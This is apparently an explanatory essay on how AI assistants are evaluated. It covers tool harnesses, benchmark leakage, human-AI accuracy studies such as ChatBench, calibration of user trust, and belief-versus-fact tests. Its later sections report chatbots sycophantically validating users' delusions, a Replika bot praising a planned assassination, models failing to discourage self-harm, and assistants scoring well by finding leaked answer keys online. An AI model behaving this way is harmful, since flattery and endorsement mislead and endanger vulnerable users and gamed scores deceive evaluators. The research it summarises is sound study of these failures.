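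Comparisons over time can mislead in the same way. The page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at just under 100% in September, but the July score came from the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. The listed gain therefore reflects both a much better model and a change of software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's use of the 99.9% figure, although ARC Prize had published both scores on the day the model came out.

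According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A company choosing an assistant would probably care more about the second, if the company's software will use those features.

ARC Prize is stricter about software written for a particular game. The Decoder recounts a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the 97.1% was arguably the achievement of the people who wrote the harness, because they had put some of their own understanding of the familiar game into it, and that understanding didn't transfer to the unfamiliar one. The provider adapter, by contrast, preserves what the model has worked out for itself.

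A harness can also let the model build its own tools. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to navigate, then others to handle combat and predict patrol movements, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no code interpreter or notepad.

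But those people could remember what they were thinking a move earlier, and in this respect the Provider Adapter seems closer to the human test conditions than the Standard harness does. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

### Testing the whole system

If the harness matters this much, perhaps testers should stop trying to score the model separately. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind take this view in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across the full range of mental abilities. The paper divides these abilities into ten groups, including memory, reasoning and attention. It proposes testing AI systems and a broad sample of adults on the same tasks, then calculating the percentage of people each system outperforms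 at each ability.

One recommendation is to evaluate the system as a whole, including any built-in tools. The main reasons given are practical. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would be a poor predictor of how the system will perform in use. Another argument is that the human brain also has specialised parts, and nobody thinks a test of a person has to isolate one of them.

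They accept that this has awkward results. The intelligence we attribute to a model would depend on the harness around it, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which would measure only how well a system searches if it can use the internet. They offer no general rule and say testers need to consider each test separately.

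Their definition of memory suggests a partial answer, though. It covers any way of storing and retrieving information over time. If the museum assistant saved a note last week and retrieves it today, that counts as memory. Opening a web page for the first time doesn't, because the assistant never stored anything there. A memory test could therefore leave the assistant's own notes available and turn off the web. This would be fairer to an assistant that depends on its notes than removing every tool, and it would still keep the test from becoming a test of search.

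Burnell and colleagues say that, at a minimum, people being compared with an AI should have the same tools it has. Suppose an assistant with a search engine answers 90% of a set of history questions correctly, while people answer 30% from memory and 85% when they can search. The assistant is 60 points ahead of people without a search engine, mostly because it has one, but only 5 points ahead of people who can also search.

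Giving a person and an AI assistant the same tools doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A person may need several minutes to read three pages, while an assistant can read dozens in that time, so the result depends heavily on the time limit. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed as well, which would at least show the difference in speed. They also say their tests can't replace trials of a system in the work it will do.

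A whole-system score is a better guide than a tool gain to what users will get, although some critics object that it doesn't separate the model from the engineering around it. The tool gain helps a developer decide whether to improve the model or the search engine.

### Finding the answers instead of working them out

An assistant with web access may find a test's answers online, a problem that neither kind of score reveals by itself. Researchers often publish a benchmark's questions and answers for others to use, and people copy them into papers, forums and other collections. When the assistant searches with the wording of a test question, the best match may be a page with that exact question and its answer.

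Test answers posted online can also get into a model's training text, where they may raise its score with or without tools. Leakage through search raises only the score with tools, so the whole increase is counted as a gain from tools. It can also happen long after training ends. A hot-dog championship that Thomas Germain made up appeared in Google's AI summaries a day after he published it, and there is no reason to expect an answer key to take longer.

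Suppose the museum assistant's records show that it opened a copy of the answer key on 30 of the 200 questions and got all 30 right. The tester blocks every copy she can find and asks those questions again. This time the assistant gets 21 right, so its total falls from 170 to 161 and its tool gain falls from 25 points to 20.5. Deleting the 30 questions instead would be less informative, because widely copied questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

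The tester wants to predict how well the assistant will answer visitors' questions, which don't come with an answer key. A leaked key can therefore make the test score a bad predictor, even if every answer is true and well supported. An accurate key is a very reliable source, and a reliabilist could say that an answer taken from it is better supported than one the assistant pieced together from several web pages.

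One precaution is to ask about recent events. If a museum changed its hours last week, the model can't have learned the new ones in training, and nobody is likely to have put them in an answer key yet. Almost all of the gain on such questions should come from retrieval. But the questions go out of date quickly, and once the tester publishes them, the answers are online too. Results on them are also weak evidence of how the assistant handles older or more obscure facts.

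Testers can also replace the live web with a closed collection of saved pages. This lets them remove any answer keys in advance, know whether the answer is in the collection, and give every assistant the same material. It also makes source-swapping tests easy to run. But a closed collection can't reproduce the changing and sometimes deceptive web that the assistant will face in use.

Blocking particular sites keeps the rest of the web available, but it only works for copies of the test that the tester knows about. She should also read the records of what the assistant searched for and opened, since she may find an unexpected copy there.

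Keeping the questions secret avoids many of these problems but is hard to combine with web search. Each time an assistant searches for the answer to a secret question, it sends part of that question to an outside company. ARC Prize says it does not allow web search because searches could leak its unpublished games. Even without search, it has to send those games to the companies whose models it tests. It requires them not to keep the data, but still calls this set "Semi-Private" because some leakage is possible. A fully private set is available only to a few trusted parties. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports record scores only on these two sets, to limit the effect of models having already seen the tasks.

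ARC Prize also compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks, since a change in the gap between them can be a sign of exposure. This works only if the tester knows how the two sets differ in difficulty. The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder, so ARC Prize expects lower scores on them and checks that the two scores are within 15 points of each other. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored higher on the public games, with 13.3% compared to 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference is within the permitted range, and the scores alone don't show whether it is due to chance or to the model having learned something about the public games in training.

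## How accuracy changes when people ask the questions

Most tests give an AI system a complete question written by the tester, even when the system can search the web. Users write their own questions and may leave out necessary details. If a museum visitor types "open monday?" without naming the museum, the assistant may give the correct hours for a different one. AI-alone accuracy is the share of questions an AI answers correctly when it is given the full test question and no person is involved. It may be a poor guide to user-AI accuracy, the share that people answer correctly after working with the AI.

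### The same questions with and without a person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured models' accuracy both when they were tested alone and when people asked the questions. It used 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark: 228 on mathematics at three levels, 84 on physics and 84 on moral judgements. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Both came out in 2024 and are far weaker than current models, so the scores themselves are weak evidence of how today's assistants would perform.

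The main study had 650 participants. Each answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot. Some could go straight to the chatbot, while others had to answer each question by themselves first. Participants earned ten cents for every correct answer. They could write to the chatbot however they liked but couldn't copy and paste the question, because Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind and no text to copy. The study and its two pilots produced 7,336 conversations, but the main analysis excludes the pilots.

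They also tested the models alone, 50 times per question. In the letter-only method, which many leaderboards use, the model gets five sample questions with answers and must reply with a single letter. In the free-text method, it gets the question and the options without further instructions and can answer in any form, and GPT-4o then extracts the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column is for people who went straight to the chatbot. People who first answered on their own scored within six percentage points of that group in every row.

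| Subject | Model | Person alone | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Elementary maths | Llama | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
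| High school maths | Llama | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | Llama | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | Llama | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | Llama | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

The letter-only scores differed from user-AI accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Much of this gap is probably because the model can't write out its working when it answers with only a letter. GPT-4o did far better at maths when it could write freely, but hardly any better at conceptual physics, which needs less calculation. Scores from the free-text method, which is closer to what a chatbot does, differed from user-AI accuracy by 10 points.

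People using GPT-4o for maths and physics scored 7 to 21 points below the model alone, while people using Llama for moral questions scored 23 points above Llama alone. As a result, the gap between the two models shrank from 25 points when they worked alone to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when people answered the question themselves before consulting it. A museum choosing between a large model and a cheap one that runs on visitors' phones could overestimate the large model's advantage if it compared only how the models score alone.

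The table also shows augmentation, which is how much better a person does with the AI than without it. GPT-4o added 29 points in both high school maths and physics. Llama's users did 7 points worse on moral questions than people working alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

Averages over a subject can hide differences between questions, so Chang and colleagues also checked whether people using the AI did well on the same questions that it answered well alone. The correlation was only about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. Each question had few answers from people, and this noise lowers the correlation. But the researchers calculated that even with this noise, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with the AI had been as accurate on each question as the AI alone. Combining the AI's accuracy with that of people alone gave better predictions of how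 people did with the AI, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63.

### What people leave out

Chang and colleagues counted a conversation as resembling the benchmark if the person's first real message closely restated the question, the model answered it, and the person submitted that answer. Only 34% of conversations met all three conditions. The ban on pasting probably lowered this figure, since pasting the whole question would have nearly reproduced the free-text test.

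One question in the study describes a bag of four red and six blue marbles. Someone draws a marble, doesn't put it back, and draws another. What is the probability that both are the same colour? The answer is

$$\frac{4}{10}\cdot\frac{3}{9} + \frac{6}{10}\cdot\frac{5}{9} = \frac{7}{15}.$$

Suppose a participant forgets to mention that the first marble stays out of the bag. The model might calculate as if the marble goes back and answer 13/25, or 0.52. That isn't among the options, and the nearest one, 8/15, is wrong. The model's arithmetic is correct, and it could have solved the original problem, but the participant asked a different one.

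This kind of substitution seems to have caused many of the errors. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always got right alone. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of them, the person's first real message did not closely restate the question. GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the percentages are approximate.

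Missing information can matter more in medicine, where people may not know which details are important. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that can draw on internet searches. When the models received the full description, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with people, they mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of cases, depending on the model. The people's final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

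Accuracy fell when people described the situation and again when they chose from the model's suggestions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the person added more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Choosing was also difficult because the models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct.

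Participants with a chatbot were no better than a comparison group at deciding what to do, and worse at naming medical conditions. In ChatBench, people usually did better with the AI. The two results are compatible because the studies used different comparisons. ChatBench's participants had no other help when they worked alone, whereas most of the medical comparison group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

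A chatbot could compensate for an incomplete message by asking for the missing information, but a test that supplies the full question doesn't measure this ability. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it without human users. They gave six models 46 short, puzzling stories and asked for the hidden explanation behind each. No model solved any of the puzzles when it had to answer immediately. When the models had up to 20 turns to ask yes-or-no questions or propose answers, the best solved 30.4% and the worst 4.3%.

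### Learning how to ask

People also change how they write to a model as they get used to it. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) made a smaller, earlier version of ChatBench's comparison, with 342 people, 30 MMLU questions and four models from before ChatGPT. Each person answered half the questions alone and half with one of the models.

Over a session, people phrased fewer of their prompts as questions and included the answer options more often. One person found that Davinci, an early version of GPT-3, responded better to "cancer is caused by..." than to "what causes cancer?". Davinci could continue text but had no special training in following instructions, so an unfinished sentence suited it. A person's accuracy with an AI therefore depends partly on their experience with that model. ChatBench's participants had only nine questions in which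 to learn, so regular users might have done better.

Lee and colleagues also found that the best model alone was not always the best assistant. TextBabbage, the smallest of the four, scored lowest alone on nutrition questions, yet people did as well with it as with any other model. On US foreign policy, Davinci scored highest alone and Jumbo lowest, but people did better with Jumbo. Such reversals were in the minority, and each subject had only six questions. Lee and colleagues also tested the models alone with the letter-only method, which was the worse predictor in ChatBench, so a better test might have removed some of the reversals.

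### Corrections in both directions

The ChatBench participants who answered first show what the AI changed. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and spoiled 10% of their right ones. If a person gets a share $a$ of questions right alone, these rates would give a new share of

$$a' = 0.90a + 0.54(1-a).$$

Someone who was right half the time alone would be right 72% of the time with AI. The benefit would disappear for someone who was right about 84% of the time alone, because they would have so few wrong answers to correct that the right answers they changed to wrong ones would cancel out the corrections. However, the rates of correcting and spoiling answers are averages over both models and all subjects, and they can't hold everywhere. In the Llama group, people alone got 79% of the moral questions right, so the formula predicts a small gain, but those who answered first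 and then used Llama scored 74%.

People seem to benefit mostly by adopting the chatbot's answer. In the pilots, when people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, their new answer matched the chatbot's in 63 of 66 cases.

But people also improved on the models. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which people correctly answered questions that the AI alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of them, the model gave the right answer, so the person's phrasing apparently drew out something that the full exam question did not. In the rest, the person chose correctly without getting the right answer from the model. This happened more often with Llama, which made more mistakes for people to catch. Some of these successes were probably lucky guesses, since each question had only four options.

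### Simulating the user

Studies with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so Chang and colleagues tried having GPT-4o play the person. They gave it a question and told it to get the answer from a chatbot. GPT-4o wrote an opening message, and after each reply it either chose an answer or wrote another message.

They then trained this simulated user on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. Each message the person sent was one training example, and so was the final answer. For each of the other 159 questions, they generated ten new conversations and compared the results with those of real people. They also compared the simulator with the two AI-alone tests and with IQA-EVAL, an earlier simulator that relies on written instructions instead of training.

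| Method of predicting user-AI accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error in points, GPT-4o | Average error in points, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 | 40 |
| AI alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 0.43 | 18 | 22 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

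Before training, the simulated user greatly overestimated how well people would do, because it didn't reproduce their mistakes. GPT-4o can solve many of these questions itself and probably describes them more completely than a hurried person would. IQA-EVAL instructs the simulated user to include all the necessary information, which rules out one of the main causes of human error. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients also did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly.

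Training raised the simulator's correlations by 22 and 26 points, but the free-text test is a tougher comparison than the untrained simulator. That test involves no simulated person, yet its correlation for Llama was 0.61, only 0.04 below the trained simulator's 0.65. A correlation of 0.65 also accounts for only about 40% of the variation between questions. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, because questions were included with as few as five answers from real people. But the simulator was trained and tested on the same five subjects and two chatbots, so it could be less accurate on other subjects or with newer models.

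### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated ChatBench directly with 2026 models. One obstacle is a lack of data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that no public collection of conversations with current leading models compares with WildChat, a large set of ChatGPT conversations. It therefore sends old WildChat prompts to newer models. These prompts still lack whatever the original users left out, but this method can't show how those users would have responded to a better answer.

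The closest parallel is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices who could use several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, except on short-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In ChatBench, people using GPT-4o for maths and physics also scored between unaided people and the model alone, so this pattern has outlasted at least one generation of models.

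Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, instead of having them talk to the model. The questions were those where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Nobody could lose accuracy by leaving out details, because the model had already been given the full question. The gain came mainly from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. The 5.3-point rise on questions it got wrong could have been chance.

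### When the AI guides the person

In ChatBench, the person decides what to ask, whereas in *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) the AI gives instructions and the person carries them out. The assistant sees a simulated building from the viewpoint of a simulated person and guides that person through 120 tasks, such as finding a lost object or cleaning up broken glass. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the person. A task counts as a success only if every required object ends up in the right state.

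Each task also has a static version, which stops just before the assistant has to respond and has it answer one question about what it has seen. In one interactive task, for example, the assistant has to help the person fetch two bottles of coconut milk, while in the static version it only has to say where they are. All eight models that took both versions scored lower in the interactive one, by 11 to 31 points. Claude Fable 5.1, the best in both, fell from 61.7% to 41.7%.

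The change in accuracy depended on the type of task. When the assistant had to prevent a mistake, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 75% on static questions to 15% in interactive use. In one such task, a person is about to bake dough without first scoring an X in it. The static question is whether the assistant should interrupt, which reveals that something may be wrong. In the interactive version, the assistant has to notice the problem itself and speak up in time. On tasks that called for a single decision, Claude Fable 5.1 did better interactively, scoring 85% rather than 70%.

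This gap has different causes from ChatBench's. An interactive task can fail at any of many steps, whereas a static item needs one good answer. Wang and colleagues traced each failed task to its first error, and 70–86% of these errors were failures to see or remember something. The simulated person rarely caused the failures, since it completed every task when it received perfect guidance.

Three real people took the simulated person's place on 36 of the tasks. With Claude Fable 5.1 as the assistant, they completed 15 or 16 tasks each, compared with 13 when Gemini simulated the person. So the simulation slightly underestimated how well people did, whereas ChatBench's untrained simulator greatly overestimated it. InteractiveWorld supplies the opening request, and following clear instructions may be easier to simulate than deciding what to ask.

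## What people come to believe from an AI's answers

An assistant can correctly tell a visitor that the museum opens at ten without giving her that knowledge, because she may not believe the answer. If she does believe it, her reason matters. If she accepts every answer that sounds confident, she is right about the museum's hours but would have believed the wrong hours just as readily. A wrong answer does little harm to someone who doubts it and checks the museum's website. How much a user gains or loses from an assistant's answers therefore depends partly on how well she can tell which ones to believe.

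### Two gaps

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this ability in 301 people. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer and used the probability that it would call the answer true. In one illustration, a model is only 46% confident in a wrong answer, but someone who reads its explanation is 95% confident in that answer.

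The calibration gap concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in group $m$, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share that are right. The gap is the difference between people's error and the model's.

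The discrimination gap concerns whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It is measured by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about museums and gets six right. A visitor is 90% confident in every answer, so her calibration error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Discrimination is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets more confidence, with ties counted as half. The visitor's discrimination is 0.5, because she rates all the answers alike. The model is 80% confident in five answers, four of them right, and 40% confident in the other five, two of them right, so its calibration error is zero. Of the 24 pairs, the right answer has more confidence in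 12 and equal confidence in 10, so the model's discrimination is 17/24, or about 0.71. Between the visitor and the model, the calibration gap is therefore 0.3 and the discrimination gap is about 0.21.

The real gaps were similar in places. In the table, "matched wording" means that the explanation sounded about as sure as the model was.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
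| Calibration error, people with ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people with matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, people with ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, people with matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

When given ordinary explanations, people did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why people had trouble telling right answers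 from wrong ones.

### Length and wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and that statement. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

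People paid attention to phrases such as "I am not sure". To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to 65% confidence, and "sure" above 75%. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The researchers chose these cut-offs because they worked well on the same ratings, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was still 0.65, up from 0.59 with ordinary explanations.

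Matched wording helped people recognise doubtful answers, but it didn't lead them to better ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also had to answer each question themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They usually had nothing better to replace a doubtful answer with. They could still have avoided a false belief by suspending judgement, which a forced choice between four options doesn't record. Outside the experiment, they could also have looked the answer up.

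### What the user already believes

Users also bring their own beliefs, and an assistant may have to recognise a mistaken belief before it can help someone correct it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that tests whether models distinguish what someone believes from what is true. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" X is false in half of the questions, but the correct answer is always yes.

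In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the research, gives the example of someone who tells ChatGPT that she believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction she believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering 10%.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports on a study of 24 models. GPT-4o and newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, but the difference was only 1.6% when the question was about what another person, "Mary", believed. These newer models were also about 91% accurate at judging whether claims were true. They could apparently recognise a falsehood and attribute it to someone else, but often failed to do both when the user believed it.

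Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten models with publicly available weights on the task, using 18 phrases. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

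They attribute the errors to "task confusion", in which the model answers whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Changing the instructions gave stronger evidence. On false claims with phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy from 48.3% to 80.7%, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%.

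So this part of KaBLE partly measures how a model interprets an odd question. People rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said, and someone who does may want to know whether it is true. A helpful reply to Zou's example would say that the user believes the 10% figure and that the figure is wrong, but the test allows only "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". Task confusion may not explain every failure, since the models still failed on about a fifth of the false claims after the instruction. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models or multi-turn conversations.

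### Delusions shared with a chatbot

Models can also make the opposite mistake by going along with a false belief. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users and validate what they say. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) argues that repeated validation can produce "distributed delusions", which belong to the interaction between a person and an AI. Osler uses "delusion" broadly to mean beliefs that have lost touch with reality, whether or not the person has a mental illness.

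Osler's argument builds on the idea that tools such as Otto's notebook can be part of someone's thinking. She treats this as a matter of degree that depends on factors such as how much the person uses and trusts the tool and how personal it is. She imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot that keeps a record of their conversations. One day it lists a museum that doesn't exist among his favourite places, and he sets out to find somewhere he seems to remember. In Osler's view, the chatbot has distorted his process of remembering as well as given him false information.

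In that example, a single reply contains the error. Osler is more interested in cases where the user supplies the false belief and the chatbot reinforces and builds on it. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Doctors later judged that he was suffering from psychosis. In the weeks before, he had told Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin. Sarai replied that it was impressed and called his plan wise. When he considered acting early, it assured him that the plan was still viable.

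Osler thinks Sarai was a tool for storing and developing Chail's plans, but also seemed to be another person who shared his view of reality. People often check their experiences with others, as when someone who hears a ringing noise asks her partner whether he hears it too. A chatbot can seem to provide this kind of confirmation even though its only information about what is happening comes from the user.

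This can happen without any obviously false statement. In another of Osler's examples, a user asks how to retrieve a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. The chatbot suggests talking to her mother, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. Each suggestion would be sensible if the vault existed, but by making them the chatbot treats the vault as real. Osler doubts that better fact-checking would solve the problem, because a chatbot can't look up most of what people tell it about their families and daily lives.

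### A simpler explanation

A simpler account than distributed delusion is that the false belief is in the user's head, and the chatbot either misinforms or flatters them. Misinformation explains the imaginary museum well, but not the Swiss vault. Flattery is a more serious alternative to Osler's account if it can build up a false belief over many replies that are each true.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) showed in a simulation that a sycophantic chatbot can lead a user into false beliefs even if she updates her beliefs perfectly according to the rules of probability. In each round, the simulated user states an opinion on a question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and is more likely to state the view she finds more probable. The bot has two relevant facts. An impartial bot reports one at random,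 while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports her stated opinion and may make it up.

The user almost never became 99% sure of the false view within 100 rounds when the bot was always impartial, but she did half the time when it was always sycophantic. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, she became that sure significantly more often than with the impartial bot.

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the bot to true facts. This made such spirals rarer but didn't eliminate them, and their settings show why. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false view. If the user states the false view, a fully sycophantic bot can find a true but misleading fact unless both facts support the truth, so it reports one with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. If she states the true view, it reports a misleading fact only when both are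 misleading, with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If $q$ is her confidence in the false view, the chance that the next fact misleads her is

$$0.64q + 0.16(1-q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.$$

This passes one half when $q$ is about 0.71. Beyond that point, true facts tend to push her further from the truth. If she thinks the bot is impartial, each misleading fact multiplies her odds on the false view by 1.5, and each accurate one divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she will be more than 99% sure of the false view after hearing twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones.

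Warning the user that the bot might be sycophantic reduced the risk but didn't remove it. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources of evidence, so the result shows how a spiral could happen but not how often one does. It also shows that a false belief can grow out of a long exchange in which the bot says nothing false, and still be entirely the user's own. So the gradual growth Osler describes isn't evidence that a delusion is distributed.

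Her account would have more support if the belief depended on continued access to the chatbot, as Otto's belief about the museum's address depends on his notebook. But Chail seems to have known what he intended without consulting it. When a police officer stopped him, he said, "I'm here to kill the queen". Some details of his plan may have existed only in the chat, but that is better evidence that the chat was part of his planning than that it was part of his delusion.

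The flattery account still has to include much of what Osler describes. Agreement from something that seems like a person may persuade a user more than the same words in a notebook, and the user's growing confidence affects what the chatbot says next. Osler accepts that readers can reject the theory of distributed cognition and still agree that these conversations do more than pass on false information.

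### Evidence from long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The researchers selected these people because they had reported harm, so the figures can't show how common such conversations are. Nor can they show whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them.

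Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using nearly the same set of messages. An AI judge labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then fitted a statistical model in which each message endorsing a delusion makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. This model fitted the data much better than a version in which chatbots had no influence on users.

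The table shows the four kinds of influence. Strength and average effect are in log-odds, where an increase of about 0.7 doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion. The half-life is how many turns the affected speaker takes before the influence falls by half.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average effect over the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
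| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, whose effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average effect, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional message. A chatbot that stopped mirroring the user's latest message could therefore still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier statements.

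These results show that each side's messages help to predict the other's, but they don't establish causation. If a conversation stays on a delusional topic for hours, this will happen even if neither side is changing the other's mind. An experiment could test for influence, but deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical. The results count against the view that chatbots merely repeat what users already believe. They don't favour Osler's account over the flattery account, because two separate parties can also influence each other.

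In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on logs from 18 such users. They replayed 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, and had each model reply to every user message. A judge model classed a reply as delusional if, for example, it endorsed a delusion. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, 50.3% for GPT-4o, and about 70% for xAI's Grok 4.20 when it didn't reason first. A company's newest or largest model was not always the safest.

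Giving the models more of the earlier conversation made several problems worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after Moore and colleagues accounted for how often the chatbot had already given such replies. A test that used only the last few messages would have underestimated both problems.

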